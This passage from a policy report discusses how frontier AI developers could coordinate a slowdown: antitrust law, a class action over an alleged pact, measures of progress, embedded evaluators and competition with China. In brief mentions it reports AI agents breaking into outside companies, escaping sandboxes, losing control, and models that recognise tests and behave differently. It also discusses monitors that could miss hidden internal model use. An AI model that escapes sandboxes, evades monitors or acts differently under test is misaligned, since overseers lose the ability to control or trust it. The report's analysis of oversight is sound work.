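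| INPO | 26 utilities by about 2010 | Repairs and training, but no customers lost to rivals | Regular inspections | Shame, insurance, referral to the regulator | The NRC could close a plant |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies | Pollution controls | Public emissions data, but companies graded themselves | Expulsion, never used | General fear of regulation |
| Montreal Protocol | Many governments, few large producers | New factories, partly repaid by higher prices | Production reports and air samples | Trade restrictions | Already law |

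Frontier AI has fewer leading developers than INPO had members, which should make restraint easier to coordinate. But newcomers can arrive much faster in AI. Developers of open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, whereas nobody could build a competing nuclear plant in half a year. Trade restrictions on outsiders would also be harder to enforce than they were under the ozone treaty, because CFCs travel in tanks and inside refrigerators, while anyone can download an open-weight model across a border.

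The comparison is weakest on cost. The biologists postponed experiments and the utilities gave up no customers, but an AI company that slows down may lose its customers to a better model. Even DuPont could offer buyers a gas that did the same job at a higher price, while a less capable model does a worse job. Dugoua's ratchet might still work if a first binding limit led companies to invest in safety research that made a stricter limit affordable. However, AI developers have no list of plausible ways to make a very capable system safe, whereas any competent chemist in 1974 could list a couple of dozen plausible CFC substitutes.

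CFCs eventually show up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. A company can also profit from a secret model by using it for its own research, whereas a biologist could not profit from an unpublished result. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because a law made factories report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

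AI companies share a reputation, as chemical companies and reactor operators did, and the July break-in at Hugging Face damaged other AI companies' reputations as well as OpenAI's. A shared reputation may be enough to start a joint program, but Responsible Care shows that it can achieve little when nobody punishes careless members. INPO's members had a stronger reason to watch one another because they would share the cost of an accident. No similar arrangement makes Anthropic pay for a disaster at xAI, and no insurance pool could cover a disaster as large as some developers fear.

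The nuclear operators answered to an agency that already licensed their plants, and DuPont had seen the US government ban most CFC aerosols before anyone proposed a treaty. The outside audits in the White House accord resemble how INPO began, but the accord gives no agency the power to stop a developer that fails an audit.

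## Would an agreement to slow down break antitrust law?

An agreement among the leading American developers to slow down would probably break US antitrust law unless Congress had authorized or required it. Agreements to share safety information are much easier to defend. Much of what the companies have discussed falls between the two. Their main reason for cooperating is that competition is dangerous, and that argument carries little weight under the usual legal tests.

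### Two ways of judging a deal between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would outlaw most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking what harm they did or why the parties made them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm in each case.

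A joint pause could count as a limit on output, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). AI companies compete largely by releasing better models. If they agree on how fast models may improve or when to release them, they stop competing on something buyers care about a great deal, even though each company can still answer as many questions as customers will pay for. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm analysis, treats a limit on the quality or pace of production as an output restriction too.

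A court might still apply the rule of reason. Felstead notes that judges sometimes do so when an arrangement is unfamiliar, or when rivals must cooperate for the product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of the game.

He applies this to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe. Companies run little risk if they each pause without any understanding between them, but considerable risk if they sign a contract to pause. Sharing an auditor doesn't remove the problem, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work. However, objective tests by an independent auditor would strengthen the case for judging the arrangement under the rule of reason. Pausing because a law requires it doesn't break antitrust rules.

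The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. A sympathetic federal administration therefore can't protect the companies just by declining to sue them.

### Safety as a defense

Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to overcome *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The Society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid too low and then cut corners, producing buildings and bridges that could endanger the public.

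The Court ruled against the Society without deciding whether this prediction was right. It held that under the rule of reason, judges ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition. They may not ask whether competition is good, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

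AI companies that say competition forces them to build models too fast make nearly the same argument. They could answer that an AI catastrophe might kill far more people than a bad bridge, but the Court's reasoning leaves that point to Congress. They would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition. The Court accepted that professional rules can sometimes do this, and a shared safety test might too, by letting customers compare models. An agreement to limit the speed of development would be much harder to defend this way.

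Companies that cooperate on safety can also delay safety improvements. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a joint program to control smog. The carmakers had agreed to share their pollution-control patents without royalties. According to the government, they had also agreed that none of them would install a device before the others, so none had much reason to develop one quickly. The government alleged, for example, that they agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 model year to install a device for controlling engine fumes on cars sold outside California, although they could have installed it a year earlier.

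The carmakers denied the charges and settled later that year. They accepted a consent decree, a court order both sides agree to, that barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information. The case doesn't bind later courts because it never went to trial, but it explains why enforcers distrust joint safety programs. AI developers want to delay the dangerous product, not the safety equipment, as the carmakers allegedly did. But in AI, safety work can be hard to separate from the dangerous product, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable.

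### Following a rival, or agreeing with one

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so Google and OpenAI would not break it if Google delayed a model because it saw OpenAI delay one. The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm watches the other and responds, could therefore be lawful if the firms never discussed it. But the strategy needs prompt, reliable information about rivals, and an arrangement to provide that information could itself be an agreement.

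Courts may also infer an agreement from the circumstances, even if the companies signed nothing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behavior alone is not enough. Courts often look for conduct that would cost a company money unless its rivals did the same. AI developers have said publicly that slowing down alone would be costly, so if they all slowed at once, plaintiffs could use this prisoner's dilemma as evidence of an agreement.

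A recent case about memory chips illustrates the distinction. The plaintiffs alleged that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cut production simultaneously and coordinated a shift to another kind of memory. The companies argued that competitors in a concentrated market naturally watch each other like hawks. Judge Noël Wise replied that the allegations were "more akin to hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). She let the suit proceed in November. An earlier suit against the same companies, over supply limits in 2016 to 2018, failed on appeal in 2022.

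An offer made in public can still be unlawful, and the FTC can act against an invitation that nobody accepts. In 2006 Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers, settled FTC charges that its chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to invite its only major rival to stop competing on price. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down might raise a similar question, though it was too vague for a rival to accept.

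Companies have much more freedom when they ask the government for a law. In a 1961 case brought by Noerr Motor Freight, a trucking company, the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers, even if that was their aim. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* extended this protection to lobbying executive officials in 1965. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, AI companies may jointly petition for a law limiting how fast all of them develop AI.

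Antitrust law protects companies that petition the government together, but not a joint slowdown meant to pressure the government into granting their request. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this was illegal price-fixing, even though the lawyers were trying to change government policy. By the same reasoning, AI companies may jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development, but may not agree to slow down as a way of pressuring Congress to act.

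### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). They seek damages and an order barring the companies from jointly limiting development speed, computing power, training or release dates, though each company could still slow down on its own.

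The plaintiffs say that the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they trace its beginnings to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement harms subscribers, who will get slower improvements for their money. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they also argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

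*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that all the plaintiffs' evidence comes from public statements and press reports. They rely heavily on statements made over four days. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the day after that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that the decision to go ahead without one proves intent.

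Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it refers to private contacts rather than matching public opinions. But it doesn't show that the companies discussed speed, and joint work on testing would be much easier to defend. The September replies set no cap, rate or date. Amodei's request for a waiver could equally suggest that the companies had not yet agreed on anything. They also kept competing, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the suit. The July statement also asked the government to help slow automated AI development, so the companies can argue that Noerr-Pennington protects it.

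The harm would be difficult to measure, because the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would otherwise have been. If 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less, they lose $20 million a month. Tripled damages would be $60 million a month, or $720 million over a year, which is about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. An order forbidding coordination might therefore matter more to the companies than the damages, though suits by business customers could increase the total.

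So far the court has dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let it separate. By early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the plaintiffs had a valid claim.

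Four nonprofits want nearly the opposite. On 12 November they asked a state court in San Francisco to stop five AI companies, including the four in *Buist*, from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If both suits succeeded, the companies could obey both courts, because stopping under a court order isn't an agreement with competitors.

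### Permission to talk, or permission to slow down?

Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between the companies, or at least to allow them under a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption from antitrust liability, which would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

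The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use it to keep competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor under Biden, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the same period, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Mondaq collects the statements of the four current and former antitrust officials in this debate.

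Kanter's answer works well for sharing information about threats. It doesn't help a company that would slow down if its rivals did, because the kind of agreement that company needs would stay illegal. Khan's answer is weaker where the danger is a catastrophe, because a lawsuit over a defective product would come too late. But with a broad exemption, the public would have to trust companies that might also use the talks to delay rivals or share commercial plans.

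Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Antitrust Division, also thought existing law was sufficient, but he offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. In September he said the department was considering guidance on AI safety. It doesn't appear to have issued any by early December.

Companies lack even general guidance on working with competitors. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines in December 2024. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had issued none when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* described the gap. The Antitrust Division has also had several leaders this year. Its previous head left in February. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted an acting chief who was open to "creative solutions". Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division in July, according to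 Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A company that relies on one official's assurance may therefore soon have to deal with a different official.

### What each legal route would allow

| Route | Sharing threat data | Joint safety tests | A common pace | Remaining antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement like the one for cybersecurity | Yes | Only if extended to them | No | States and private plaintiffs |
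| Business review letter | Yes | Yes, as described to the department | Very unlikely | States and private plaintiffs |
| Existing research-venture law | Partly | Yes | No | Suits, but with lower damages |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Yes | Yes | Possible but untested | Conduct outside the agreement |
| New exemption | If Congress includes it | If Congress includes it | If Congress includes it | Conduct outside the exemption |
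| Legal mandate | If required | If required | Yes, with no agreement needed | Little for conduct the law requires |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical details such as the signature of an attack and ways to block it, but not prices, output or business plans. A similar statement for AI could let one developer warn the others that its agents had learned to escape a certain kind of sandbox, but it would not let them agree on their release dates.

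A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This process would suit a shared testing program with fixed rules. Courts may find the department's view persuasive but don't have to follow it, so the plaintiffs in *Buist* could still sue.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a research venture are also liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. But the act generally doesn't protect agreements to limit members' research outside the venture. Developers could therefore use it to study alignment together, though not to slow their separate work on capabilities.

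Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can have officials work with companies on a voluntary agreement that serves national defense. The attorney general must first find that no approach less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the meetings. Companies then have a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to help companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress designed the act mainly to increase production, so officials would have to justify a slowdown on other grounds, perhaps that uncontrolled AI threatens critical infrastructure.

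The White House accord gives the companies no comparable protection, even though it asks them to meet regularly about safety standards. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

Congress can grant permission that officials can't, and it can keep that permission narrow. In 1990 it gave television companies three years to jointly develop voluntary guidelines on violent programs without breaking antitrust law. A similar law for AI could allow talks on testing and incidents, require an official to be present, and expire after a few years. It could also let developers agree on a common pace, but then Congress would have to decide whether private companies should set the limit.

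A mandate avoids that problem because a public authority sets the limit, and each company can comply without consulting the others. Companies could still break antitrust law if they secretly agreed to go slower than the mandate required.

### The European Union

European law is more explicit, because Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty lists agreements that limit or control "technical development" among those it prohibits. Regulators don't need to prove a formal agreement, since coordinated conduct or an exchange of information can be enough. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) makes this point about pricing software, but the rule covers more than prices.

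The European Commission applied the article to a case much like the American smog suit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

However, the EU treaty permits some agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, if consumers share the benefits, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop making their least efficient washing machines. It could estimate how much electricity buyers would save. AI developers seeking the same exception would have to show how much danger a slower pace removes, and estimates of that vary widely.

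## How could anyone tell whether a rival had slowed down?

An agreement to slow down will fail if cheating stays hidden for too long, so rivals need a measure of progress that they can check quickly. But AI progress has no agreed unit, and the companies keep most of the evidence to themselves.

The closest outside look at one developer's pace comes from METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. METR examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October, and interviewed staff. The estimate covers only well-defined tasks, and METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's work also shows how several measures perform in practice that an agreement might use.

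### Computing power, test scores, automation and time

Training computation is the easiest quantity to write into a rule. It is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they actually reach and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But better methods get more out of the same computation. If efficiency doubles every year, a company held to a fixed cap for two years can then do what would have taken four times the computation at the start. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A limit on computation alone would probably have missed that acceleration.

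Benchmark results come closer to what people worry about. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A company accused of breaking a limit of 1.6 could reply that the true figure might be as low as 1.5. METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach full marks, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

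The share of research done by AI is harder to define. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole could be moving only about twice as fast. If AI did half the work 12 times faster but didn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, total speed would rise by a factor of 1.8. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and found that people still did most of the research with AI as an assistant. It is unclear how a rule should count an experiment that a person chose, a model coded and both interpreted.

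Developers decide what counts as a new model, so the time between models is a less simple measure than it looks. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. By those dates the company was producing a model every month or two, while customers saw a different schedule. Training an old model further can also bring a larger gain than a new model does. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. This would reveal little about capabilities and would show whether checking was falling behind, though a laboratory could improve its checking time by checking less.

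### How well a model predicts text

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, perplexity, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, so a lower number means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is also the quantity that pretraining is designed to reduce.

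Pachocki published model scores on internal code that OpenAI had held back from training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematical model's to a choice among about 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can monitor models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

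The attraction is that a company can take the measurement before anyone knows what the model can do, and whether people or machines designed it. Pachocki himself lists four problems:

- Developers train on different data and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, adds a great deal of capability without lowering the score.
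- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, progress would appear to slow while each small gain brought a larger jump in ability.

Companies' scores are hard to compare partly because their tokens differ in length. Suppose two companies both report a score of 0.8 per token, but one company's tokens average four bytes of text and the other's average five. The first model needs 0.29 bits to predict each byte and the second needs only 0.23, so the second is better despite the identical score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, recommends reporting bits per byte for this reason. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model that is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Microsoft could do this because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into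 tokens) and OpenAI gave it permission to use the test data. A wider scheme would need a neutral body to hold the test text, since any company that had a copy could train on it.

The third problem is more serious for an agreement. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through reasoning and other later training, but their perplexity scores would have shown almost no progress. Scores have been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may work better now, but a company that reached a perplexity limit could still move its effort to later training.

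Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic has published no equivalent. thezvi suspects that securities law is one obstacle, because the company is in a quiet period until 14 December following its share sale, and investors could sue over a number missing from its prospectus.

### A violation nobody outside would notice

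Suppose developers agree to wait 90 days before using a new model in research. One company finishes model A on 1 January and announces that it will delay A's release until July for safety reasons. On 2 January its researchers start using A to design a successor, B, which they train from March to June. In July the company releases A and is praised for waiting, although it broke the agreement in January and is already using B to develop the next model.

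| Measure | What outsiders see | What internal records show |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | A busy data center | A second large run from March, which may be within the rules |
| Benchmark results | Nothing until July, then A's scores | A's scores in January and B's in June |
| AI's share of research | Nothing | A working on B from 2 January, which is the breach |
| Time between models | A long gap that looks like restraint | Two finished models in six months |
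| Perplexity | Nothing, if the company reports only released models | Scores for A and B, but not who designed B |

The only direct evidence of the breach is the record of who used A, when, and for what. Even that record is open to dispute, because safety staff have to use A during the wait to test it, and a test of whether A can write training code looks much like A writing training code. The agreement would have to specify which teams may use the model and keep their test results from the people building B.

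Anthropic broke no such agreement, but its unreleased models had the same effect on outsiders' estimates. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the public models could still argue that nothing had changed except for one jump. The estimate of 1.9 depends on models that customers had never seen. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's public risk report in August didn't correct such guesses. METR compared it with a private version and other internal data, and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public learned in November about models that Anthropic had been finishing since July.

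### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could find the breach much sooner if they could read those usage records. Anthropic named its first evaluators on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

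METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and practices without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage of work on model testing.

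OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "deep access" to resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
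| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees tell them |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
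| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these tasks is to measure how fast OpenAI is moving or to check whether it keeps its own safety commitments. In the example, METR might come across model A while examining B's training run, but only if it had agreed to study that run.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the evaluators' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack. Slack matters because staff discuss what they are really using a model for there. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms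 a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised, and said nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. These concerns are real, since each extra person with access to a model's weights or training methods is another way they could leak, but they explain limits on copying files better than limits on conversations. thezvi thinks even well-meaning companies find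 it expensive and annoying to give full access because they have intellectual property to hide.

Anthropic also redacted the November report, removing most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. That report came from a separate project that began before the embedded evaluators arrived. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR had described. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for readers to check.

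### Whose evaluators are they?

If outsiders can't see the evidence, they have to trust the evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that they shouldn't. It says that METR got part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years.

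The charge about METR concerns a personal connection through a donor, not payment by Anthropic. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to keep working may still hold back criticism. METR's conduct so far suggests that it does not, since it reported, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, that Anthropic had understated its acceleration.

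Accenture would have much more to lose from offending a client as large as alleged, though CNA's account of the Faculty partnership doesn't confirm the sum. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Both companies choose their own evaluators, which gives every candidate a reason to seem easy to work with.

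### Data centers, employees and accidents

| Source of evidence | What it can establish now | Cost to trade secrets | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whether records match claims, within the agreed scope | High inside the company, lower in public after redaction | Possibly days internally; 12 weeks from METR's start to its public report |
| Inspection of computing | How much capacity exists and roughly how hard it is working | Low for counting chips, high for reading their logs | Months for new buildings, hours with a live meter |
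| Employees' reports | Secret use of a model, and why managers allowed it | Unpredictable | The same day, if someone speaks |
| Incident disclosure | That control failed, and sometimes that a hidden model exists | Usually low | About a week to four months in this year's cases |

Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data center, and the company that owns the chips can see how much power they draw. None of this shows whether the chips are serving customers, training a new model or running an existing one as a researcher. An inspector would need the logs of jobs on each cluster to tell, but those logs also show how the company trains its models, which is what it most wants to keep from rivals. Inspectors are therefore most likely to catch a large forbidden training run, and likely to miss forbidden use of an existing model.

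An employee could report that use on the first day, but OpenAI's rules make this awkward. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. According to thezvi, OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers over information shared during an outside safety collaboration. Other employees will have noticed the firings, whether or not they were justified. METR has asked all developers to allow private staff interviews, which would help.

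Incident reports reveal hidden models only by luck, since a company whose model causes no incidents has nothing to disclose. The Hugging Face break-in exposed OpenAI's internal research model only because the agents attacked an outside company. Google took about four months to disclose Gemini's May break-ins. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face case was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI.

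More access also produces more material than a few people can read. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A standing evaluator could avoid much of this problem for a narrow rule, such as a 90-day wait, by checking one set of usage logs every week.

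A company needs to know only whether its rival kept to a limit, not how the rival builds its models. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other had complied without revealing either's methods. But it currently has broad access to one company and access to only a single training run at the other, and the companies haven't agreed on a limit for it to check.

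## Does competition with China rule out restraint?

Even if the American companies could check on one another perfectly, their agreement would not bind the Chinese ones. If the Americans slowed down for a year and Chinese developers, roughly half a year behind, did not, the Chinese would overtake them. China's armed forces would then have the best tools for finding software flaws and planning operations, and other countries would come to depend on Chinese systems. The American companies would have slowed down to make AI safe, but they would have no say in how the most powerful AI behaves. If that AI could improve itself, they might never catch up.

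Senators of both parties fear this outcome. At a hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, said that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The military worry has some basis. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defense against Chinese models already used in cyberattacks.

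The argument that competition with China rules out restraint combines three claims that need separate evidence: that America's lead is short, that Chinese developers would keep advancing if the Americans slowed, and that arriving first is worth the added danger.

### Would Chinese developers keep going?

By most estimates, the American lead is only six or seven months. Suppose it is seven, and both countries now advance at the same speed. If American developers work at half speed for a year, they make six months' progress while Chinese developers make twelve, and the lead shrinks to one month. If Chinese developers also slow to three-quarters speed, the lead shrinks to four months. If they slow to half speed, it stays at seven.

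Amodei has spoken of gaining an extra year or two for alignment research. That is longer than the US lead over China, so the United States could not take that time and stay ahead unless Chinese progress also slowed.

If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow somewhat too, even without an agreement. Followers learn from leaders, as Askell and colleagues point out, and would have less to copy if the leaders stopped advancing. Chinese companies have trailed the Americans for years without ever taking first place on Epoch AI's index. Imitation would produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of chips, and a country short of chips could keep advancing without anyone to follow. Nobody can yet tell these explanations apart, because the leaders have never slowed for long enough.

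Chinese developers have their own money and plans. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which noted that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after scientists called for a ban in October 2025. The announcement shows that Alibaba wants to advance, but it doesn't show how fast the company could do so alone.

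### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a model of two states to examine the third claim, that winning is worth the danger. It is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of the seven researchers who wrote it work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

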